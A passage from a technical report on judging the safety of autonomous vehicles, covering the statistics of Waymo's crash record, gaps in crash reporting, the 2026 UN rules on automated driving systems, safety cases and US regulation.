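
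Waymo's crash record is much weaker evidence about any single release. A release that served the whole fleet for four weeks would cover about 16 million miles. If it had no serious-injury crashes in that time, the 95 percent upper limit on its rate would be 3/16, or 0.19 per million miles, barely below the human rate of 0.21. A release ten times as dangerous as Waymo's average could easily pass. Crashes causing any injury are more common, so a change in their rate can be detected sooner. At Waymo's usual rate, we would expect about 11 injury crashes in 16 million miles. If a release doubled that rate, a test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would have about an 85 percent chance of detecting the increase within the four weeks, but only after about 11 additional injury crashes.

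The hardware has also changed. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* describes Waymo's sixth-generation system, introduced in February 2026, which has about 42 percent fewer sensors than the fifth. Waymo reports that the new system performs better, but the company's published averages do not separate the two generations.

Waymo decides whether to approve a release by testing each candidate against its own acceptance criteria, and uses the crash record only as a later check on that process. Predicting future safety from the past record therefore depends on the tests continuing to catch faults as well as they have so far. The August 2025 update that caused the school-bus violations went through this process.

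### Faults that many cars share

The statistical ranges also assume that crashes are independent, but Waymo's cars share their software, and several have made the same mistake on the same day, as with the closed freeway lanes. If injury crashes came in groups of three with a common cause, the 183 crashes would amount to 61 independent events. The range for the reduction would widen from 79–85 percent to about 77–86 percent, which hardly affects the conclusion about past driving.

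Dependence between crashes matters more when predicting future crash rates. Human drivers make mistakes separately, so next week's crash rate will probably be close to this week's. But a bad software update can put the same fault in thousands of self-driving cars overnight. A long record without such an event suggests that they have been rare so far, but it doesn't show how many people the first one might injure.

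### Freeways and new cities

Waymo's published comparison covers only surface streets, because the company has driven too few freeway miles for a separate result. The comparison therefore could not have shown whether Waymo's cars were safe enough for California's freeways. Waymo's advantage is greatest at surface-street junctions, and freeways have higher speeds and few places to stop.

The reduction in injury crashes ranges from 65 percent in Los Angeles to 90 percent in San Francisco, mostly because human crash rates differ between cities. Waymo's own rate varies less, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, so it is reasonable to expect a good result in another warm American city. None of the five areas has appreciable snow, so the record provides little evidence about northern winters. Early results in a new city are also uncertain. In Austin, IIHS found that Waymo's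 rate of reportable crashes was 3 percent higher than the human rate, based on only two crashes.

Another message in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* compares the problem to certifying airliners. Most large airliners turn out to have low accident rates, but a regulator has to judge whether a particular new type will be an exception. The human benchmark can also change. Kalra and Paddock note that the US traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because cars improved.

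### Why good averages and recalls coexist

A dangerous fault can leave the crash rate almost unchanged if the situation that triggers it is rare, just as failures in fog can barely affect a model's average test error. Suppose a car meets a stopped school bus once in 10,000 miles, passes it illegally once in 100 encounters, and hits a child once in 1,000 illegal passes. The fault then injures one child per billion miles. It would raise Waymo's injury rate from 0.67 to 0.671 per million miles, too small a change for any comparison to detect. Yet illegally passing one stopped school bus in 100 is far worse than parents or the law would accept.

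Most of the behaviour behind Waymo's recalls did not cause a collision, so it does not appear in the crash figures. To cancel the reduction in the average, the recalled faults would have had to cause more than 800 additional injury crashes.

The average is therefore a good reason to let the service continue while Waymo repairs a fault, but not to leave the fault in place. The people the fault puts at risk may also differ from those the service makes safer. A passenger benefits from fewer collisions at junctions, while a road worker behind a row of cones bears most of the risk from a car that misreads the cones.

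### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026 a driverless Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during morning drop-off. According to NHTSA (2026), the child ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV. Other children, a crossing guard and several more double-parked vehicles were nearby. Waymo reported minor injuries.

Engineers can judge whether the car drove well in this case by simulating a good human driver in the same situation. They can't judge this from a crash rate. Waymo simulates a driver who is not impaired and has "eyes on the conflict" (NIEON). This is a higher standard than the average driver, who is sometimes distracted. Waymo has no crash rate for unimpaired, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

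The result depends on how quickly the simulated driver reacts and on where the simulation begins. NHTSA's notice gives no speeds, so this example is invented. A child appears 10 metres ahead of a car travelling at 10 m/s (22 mph), and both drivers brake at 7 m/s².

| Driver | Speed before the child appears, mph | Reaction time, seconds | Speed at impact, mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 22 | 0.5 | 12 |
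| Attentive human | 22 | 0.8 | 19 |
| Slower attentive human | 22 | 1.0 | 22 |
| Attentive human who had already slowed down | 13 | 0.8 | No impact |

The software does better than an attentive human who approaches at the same speed. But a person who sees children and double-parked cars outside a school might have slowed down before anyone ran out, and would then have stopped after 7.4 metres. If the simulated driver starts at the car's speed, the comparison tests only the reaction, on the assumption that the speed was appropriate.

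NHTSA opened an investigation five days after the collision to examine that assumption. The agency is looking at whether the car drove with appropriate caution given the school, the time of day and the children nearby, and at how it behaved after the impact. A favourable simulation would not show that the car was cautious enough unless it also modelled how a careful driver approaches a school.

The same kind of model can be applied to many crashes instead of one. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 percent of them when it replaced the other driver. These results give some evidence about deaths long before road mileage can, but they depend on how accurately the simulation represents the sensors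 and the other driver's response.

### Gaps in the records

These comparisons all depend on records that NHTSA designed mainly to find defects. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says the present system is inadequate for continuously monitoring a large expansion. Companies do not have to report mileage, and several reports may describe the same crash. Teoh and colleagues had to reduce 1,692 records to 977 incidents before starting their analysis. They recommend mandatory mileage reports by month and location, standard codes for crash types and damage, and a clear distinction between a remote worker who advises a car and one who steers it.

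Jang found other ways to misread the crash data. Tow trucks took away only the driverless car in 791 crashes and the other vehicle in 159, although the driverless car was usually the one hit. Companies recover a car that can't resume driving by itself, even if the damage is slight, so towing is a poor measure of severity. Waymo and Cruise also recorded driverless operation under different codes, and a researcher who used only Waymo's code would have excluded almost every other company.

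The crash descriptions are a more serious problem, because the companies write them. Jang used a language model to classify the descriptions and checked the results against the coded fields in the same reports. The contact points showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified only 7 of these from the text. The model also classified 18 percent of crashes in which an airbag deployed as not worth reporting to the police, because their descriptions never mentioned the airbag.

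Missing details can distort even a cautious assessment. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (August 2026), Salako and Muhammad examined a safety monitor that decides whether a car may make its planned movement. The monitor can fail by missing a danger or by intervening needlessly, but a log with little detail may record only that it failed.

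Their method considers every initial belief about the monitor that fits the available evidence, and uses the least favourable one. In their example, the assessor is initially 90 percent confident that the monitor fails at most about once in 9 billion decisions. The monitor makes roughly 900 billion correct decisions, which is enough for 95 percent confidence in a stated limit on its failure rate, and then it fails once. The number of further correct decisions needed to restore that confidence depends on the log and on the assessor's other evidence:

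- If the log does not record the type of failure, about 10 billion are enough.
- If it does, and the assessor has evidence that neither type can be rarer than some tiny minimum, about 10 trillion are needed.
- If it does, but the assessor has no such evidence, no finite number is enough.

The last result follows because the most sceptical assessor could have believed that a good monitor never fails in that particular way, so a single such failure would rule out this monitor being good. Leaving out the type of failure makes no difference before the first failure, but after it, the omission reduces the required evidence here by a factor of at least a thousand.

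These scenarios are illustrative and have extremely low failure rates, so the numbers don't apply to Waymo's injury record, which has many more events and a large margin. They matter more for claims about very rare failures, including deaths. Salako and Muhammad also show that if the assessor doubts that successive decisions are independent, confidence first rises with the number of successes but eventually falls towards zero, because a long run of easy conditions could produce the same record.

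Their main results apply only between significant software updates or changes in the operating environment. They also assume that someone can classify each decision correctly. When a monitor brakes and no crash follows, engineers can't tell from the log whether braking was necessary, so they have to simulate what would have happened if it hadn't braked.

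## The 2026 UN rules: an audited argument that the car is safe

Waymo could build its crash record only by putting its cars on public roads. A regulator that must approve a car before it goes on sale needs a different kind of evidence. On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. The rules are based on a safety case, in which the manufacturer argues that its system is safe and supports each step of the argument with evidence.

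The rules start at Level 3, so they don't apply to driver assistance such as Tesla's FSD (Supervised). Japan's representative, who helped lead the drafting, told the forum that the rules rely more on company procedures, the safety case and monitoring in service than on pass/fail tests, according to *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

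### What a manufacturer has to do

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's guide to the draft, describes the main duties:

1. *Describe the operational design domain.* Besides places and weather, the description has to cover other road users and traffic, which Uber's written limits in Tempe left out.
2. *Run a safety management system.* These are the company's procedures for managing safety from development until after deployment. Internal and external auditors check them periodically.
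3. *Show that the tests are credible.* Evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and real roads. Authorities judge whether each source is suitable, and can demand demonstrations or further tests.
4. *Submit a safety case.* It has to show that the manufacturer has identified the hazards and reduced them until no unreasonable risk remains.
5. *Monitor the cars and report.* The manufacturer investigates safety-relevant events, reports them to the authorities and uses them to revise its list of hazards.

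GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises changes that the drafters proposed two weeks before the vote. One requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. An authority needs this information to interpret a simulated pass rate, because models in the driving studies passed far more turns in their home simulator than in others. Another change requires each car's mandatory data recorder to store images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. In Tempe, that would have covered the whole 5.6 seconds between the first radar detection and the impact.

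### A competent and careful driver

Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that an automated driving system (ADS) must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The draft's more specific requirements are also qualitative, such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". Sidley points out that the draft sets no numerical performance limits and prescribes no technology.

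UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) mentions only a "competent" driver in its summary, but the word "careful" adds an important requirement. A careful driver slows down outside a school before any child runs into the road, as the Santa Monica collision illustrates.

Proposed guidance on the rules treats this driver as a general concept and leaves manufacturers to explain how they determine and apply it. They may compare the car with a model driver, expected behaviour or both, and the guidance gives no approach priority, according to GlobalAutoRegs. This leaves manufacturers a lot of room in setting the standard. Even for ordinary human drivers in San Francisco, Waymo's and IIHS's estimates of the injury crash rate differ by a factor of five, and neither group was trying to describe a careful driver. If an authority accepts a manufacturer's reference driver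 without examining it, it also accepts much of the manufacturer's conclusion that the car is safe.

### Two agreements, two timetables

The forum voted on the same set of rules twice, because its members belong to two international agreements with different legal effects.

| | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the rules | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
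| Members include | EU countries, Japan, South Korea | United States, China, Canada |
| Legal effect | Binding on countries that apply it | A template that each country may adopt |
| Who reviews the safety case | An approval authority | Depends on the country |
| Do other members recognise an approval? | Yes | No |
| Start date | About 30 January 2027 | Set by each country |

UN News expected the rules to take effect in roughly a month, while a UN official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expected January 2027. The official notice supports the later date for the regulation under the 1958 Agreement. The United Nations (2026) sent the notice to members on 30 July and gave them six months to object. The regulation takes effect at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of them object. Blocking it would take objections from at least 13 of the 62 members,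 which is unlikely after a unanimous vote.

The 1998 Agreement has no common start date. The global regulation established by the June vote takes effect in a country only when that country writes it into its own law. China's mandatory standard applies to new types of vehicle from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. China's representative said in January that the national rules build on the UN draft and add more detailed provisions. Electric Autonomy's *UN adopts first global rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Canada will need to write domestic rules within the next few years.

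Mutual recognition saves manufacturers from repeating the process in every country, but it makes the first review very important. During the drafting, Switzerland asked whether a disputed paragraph on the powers of approval authorities also applied to authorities that receive an approval from abroad. Britain's representative answered that it applied only to the authority that grants the approval, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The country that grants an approval may have different road signs and driving habits from the country where the car is driven. ETSC, a European road-safety council, raised this problem about a related EU draft. It considers an audit not enough to show that a car follows another country's traffic rules, and wants tests on that country's roads.

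### One branch of a safety case

A safety case is a tree whose top claim is that the system is acceptably safe in its domain. The manufacturer keeps dividing this claim into narrower ones until it can support each one directly with evidence. Every division and every piece of evidence depends on assumptions.

Take a car that brakes automatically for pedestrians. It travels at 14 m/s (50 km/h), and its camera takes ten pictures a second. The software brakes as soon as it has found a pedestrian in three pictures. One branch of the safety case might look like this, with invented figures:

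| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | If a pedestrian appears 30 m ahead, the car fails to stop in time in at most 1 case in 800 |
| Argument | Three detections in the first five pictures leave enough room to stop |
| Evidence | The detector finds 95 percent of pedestrians per picture in tests; track tests show braking of 7 m/s² |
| Assumption | Misses in successive pictures are independent |
| Indicator | The share of pedestrians whom the detector misses in at least three of the first five pictures |
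| Alarm level | Five such pedestrians in 1,000 |

The argument has a part about distance and a part about probability. Five pictures take half a second, during which the car covers 7 m. If the brakes need another 0.3 seconds to build up pressure, the car covers 4.2 m more and has 18.8 m left. Braking at 7 m/s², it stops in another 14 m, with almost 5 m to spare.

If misses are independent, the chance of missing a pedestrian in at least three of five pictures is about 0.12 percent, or 1 in 860, and the claim holds. But suppose the detector never detects 1 percent of pedestrians, perhaps those carrying umbrellas, and misses the others slightly less often than before. It still finds 95 percent of pedestrians per picture, so the test result in the evidence row stays the same. The share of pedestrians it misses at least three times rises to 1.1 percent, about nine times the figure in the argument.

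The indicator can reveal this. Among 1,000 pedestrians, the developer would expect about one such case if misses were independent and about 11 if they were not. The chance of seeing five or more would be less than 1 percent if misses were independent and about 98 percent if they were not. The developer can therefore check the assumption with a modest amount of driving, long before anyone could find the fault in crash statistics.

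This only works if the count is correct. A car that computes the indicator from its own detections will leave out any pedestrian it never detects, and those are the worst cases. The developer needs another sensor or human labels to find them. The branch also assumes a dry road. If the surface is wet and the brakes deliver only 5 m/s², stopping takes 19.6 m, and the car reaches the pedestrian at about 10 km/h. The developer would have to exclude wet roads from the domain or lower the car's speed on them, and could use the braking measured in ordinary hard stops as a second indicator.

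### SMIRK, a safety case anyone can read

Most developers keep their safety cases private, but Markus Borg and colleagues in Sweden published theirs for SMIRK, a pedestrian-braking demonstrator they built for a simulator. They released the software with a complete safety case for its learned component. The safety case follows AMLAS, a University of York method for arguing that a learned component is safe.

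SMIRK's radar first finds an object the car may hit. A neural network then looks for a pedestrian in the camera image, and an autoencoder rejects images unlike the training data. The car brakes only if the image passes both checks. The system is deliberately limited to a rural road in clear daylight.

The safety case turns a general safety requirement into numbers. Within 80 metres, the network must detect at least 93 percent of pedestrians. In 99 percent of sequences of five images, it may miss a pedestrian at most once. False detections may occur in at most 0.1 percent of images. At ten images a second, that would allow one every 100 seconds if the network ran continuously, so the argument that the car avoids needless braking depends heavily on the radar check that comes before the network.

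The first two requirements also differ more than they seem to, and the second is the more demanding one. If a network misses 7 percent of pedestrians per picture and the misses are independent, it misses a pedestrian at least twice in 4.2 percent of five-picture runs, far above the permitted 1 percent. To meet the second requirement, it could miss no more than 3.3 percent per picture, and even less if its misses came in clusters. Any reader can do this calculation because the safety case is public.

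The team tested the network on simulated pictures held back from training, checked the results separately for groups such as children and running pedestrians, and then tested the complete system in simulated encounters. It concluded that SMIRK was safe, but only in that small domain and in that simulator. Because the training and test pictures came from the same simulator, these tests cannot show how the network would handle a real pedestrian in real light. A manufacturer applying for approval under the UN rules would have to supply that evidence from track and road tests.

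### Where the hazards and indicators come from

The UN rules leave open how a manufacturer finds its hazards and organises its argument. Several industry standards cover parts of this work.

ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise although nothing has malfunctioned. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a broken sensor or a short circuit, but the car in Tempe had no such fault. Engineers following ISO 21448 look for triggering conditions, circumstances that expose a weakness in the design, such as the afternoon shadow that misled TaxiNet. The standard classifies situations as known or unknown, and as hazardous or harmless. The developer tries to make the known hazardous situations safe and searches for unknown ones until few are likely to remain. No test can show directly how many remain, so the judgement that there are few is often the weakest part of the argument.

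ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies safety engineering to AI in road vehicles. It covers the requirements for a learned component, the data used to train and test it, and the evidence that it meets those requirements. A learned component's training examples serve as its specification, so a safety case that omits how they were chosen has a large gap.

UL 4600, a US standard written mainly by Philip Koopman, sets out what the safety case for an autonomous product should address. It relies on safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to particular claims. If an indicator crosses its limit, the claim is in doubt even if nobody has been hurt. The umbrella example works this way, but you usually can't tell from a company's total number of crashes which claim has failed.

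Choosing good indicators is hard. Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as injuries. Leading indicators count events that tend to precede harm, such as driving too close to the car ahead. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the European Commission presented a test of leading indicators in October 2026, using 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from recorded driving. Given a random crash and a random stretch of normal driving, one can correctly identify the crash about 88 percent of the time from the distance to the vehicle ahead, and 83 percent of the time from the time to collision.

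These results are useful, but the recordings came from human drivers. Waymo's cars rarely run into the vehicle in front, so their following distance may be a poor indicator of their remaining risks. Neither measure would have detected a car passing a school bus. A developer needs indicators for the assumptions in its own safety case, as well as ones that apply to every car.

### Can an outsider trust the argument?

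The people who write a safety case want it to succeed. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that this leads to confirmation bias, because someone asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. She would rather have engineers try to show that it is unsafe.

The loss of a British Nimrod patrol aircraft supports her objection. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case was only about a year old. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because the type had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. They missed the fire hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft. A team whose cars have driven 271 million driverless miles could make the same mistake.

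Outsiders also have trouble checking such arguments. A full safety case is long, and much of its evidence is test data that only the manufacturer holds. Tesla and Waymo have already kept parts of their dealings with NHTSA confidential, and manufacturers will probably want the same for safety cases. Even the authorities may find the UN text difficult to apply. In September, Britain listed requirements that lack assessment provisions, and assessment provisions that match no requirement.

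Defenders reply that a safety case records assumptions so that other people can challenge them. If Uber's software team had needed to sign the statement "pedestrians cross only at crosswalks", someone in the department that trained operators to expect jaywalkers might well have objected. A written assumption can also be publicly shown to be false, especially if the developer has set an indicator and an alarm level in advance.

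This reply is convincing for assumptions that someone has thought of, but weaker for the rest, because a developer who never considers umbrellas may never choose an indicator that detects them. The example's indicator would work only because it measures clustered misses of any kind. Such broad indicators protect against more surprises than narrow ones, but they make the cause harder to find.

The bias is easier to reduce than the secrecy. A manufacturer can pay a separate team to look for flaws in the argument, and have independent people collect the test data, as the National Academies committee suggests. An authority could ask the manufacturer what evidence would make it withdraw a claim, and reject any claim for which it has no answer. Publishing the assumptions and indicators, without the software or raw data, would let outsiders check much of the argument at little commercial cost.

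### What the drafters postponed

*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement from the international motoring federation FIA, describes the rules as the beginning of an evolving framework rather than a "definitive validation" of the technology. The drafting group plans to begin work on a second phase on 7 December 2026 in The Hague and has until January 2029 to deliver proposals. Its topics include remote assistance, priority vehicles, people who direct traffic, software updates and end-to-end networks. Waymo had trouble with each of the first four between September 2025 and May 2026.

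Britain has suggested considering requirements for how a car should behave when the remote support it expects doesn't arrive, as happened in the San Francisco power cut. The group has also postponed part of the question of where a car may stop. In July it removed text about the chosen stopping place from its draft guidance on reporting, and deferred the case in which a stopped car contributes to a collision.

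Japan has so far proposed only a way to approach the problem for end-to-end networks. It sees benefits in their flexibility and cost, but worries that investigators may be unable to reproduce a failure or find its cause. A safety case for such a network is harder to divide into branches, because the network has no boundary between perception and planning. The developer can still make claims about the whole car's behaviour, or about a separate layer that checks the network's plans.

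Updates create a more immediate problem. The Netherlands has proposed regulating AI through a company's procedures for data, testing and changes, so that each model update wouldn't need a new approval. Authorities could hardly examine every release from a company that changes its software often. But a retrained network can behave differently even when its test error stays the same, so good procedures would have to include repeating the tests the safety case depends on and checking whether the update has made an old assumption false. An update of that kind led Waymo's cars to pass school buses.

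### The American alternative

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal safety standard specifically covers automated driving systems. Federal standards have to be specific and objective, so they work better for setting a braking distance than for judging an argument about unreasonable risk. NHTSA therefore deals with most failures of driving software after deployment, through investigations and recalls. States can require more, as California did when it made Waymo obtain approval for its domain.

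A safety case for Waymo's freeway service would have needed a claim about closed lanes before the first passenger rode on a freeway, with evidence that the cars recognised cones and responded correctly to police traffic breaks. California is asking for that evidence now, after Waymo's cars entered closed sections 24 times. An authority might still have approved the service, because reviewers of a long document can easily overlook a case such as a gap between two cones.

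Waiting for approval can also lead to injuries. By Waymo's own comparison, its cars have about three fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. If that is right, each week's delay to a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would mean about 12 more injury crashes. But if a system's safety case is too optimistic and the system is more dangerous than human drivers, the same delay would prevent injuries. The authority may be unable to tell before deployment which kind of system it is assessing.

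The United States voted for the global regulation and is expected under the 1998 Agreement to begin a domestic process. If NHTSA finds that it can't incorporate the rules, it must explain why in writing, according to its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't copy the text into its regulations. For now, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases, work zones and remote assistance. It is taking comments until 31 July 2027.

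A binding requirement could come sooner from Congress. In February 2026 Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act, H.R. 7390, which would require developers to prepare a safety case. It would also expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace the differing state rules with a federal framework. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, a member will have to introduce it again.
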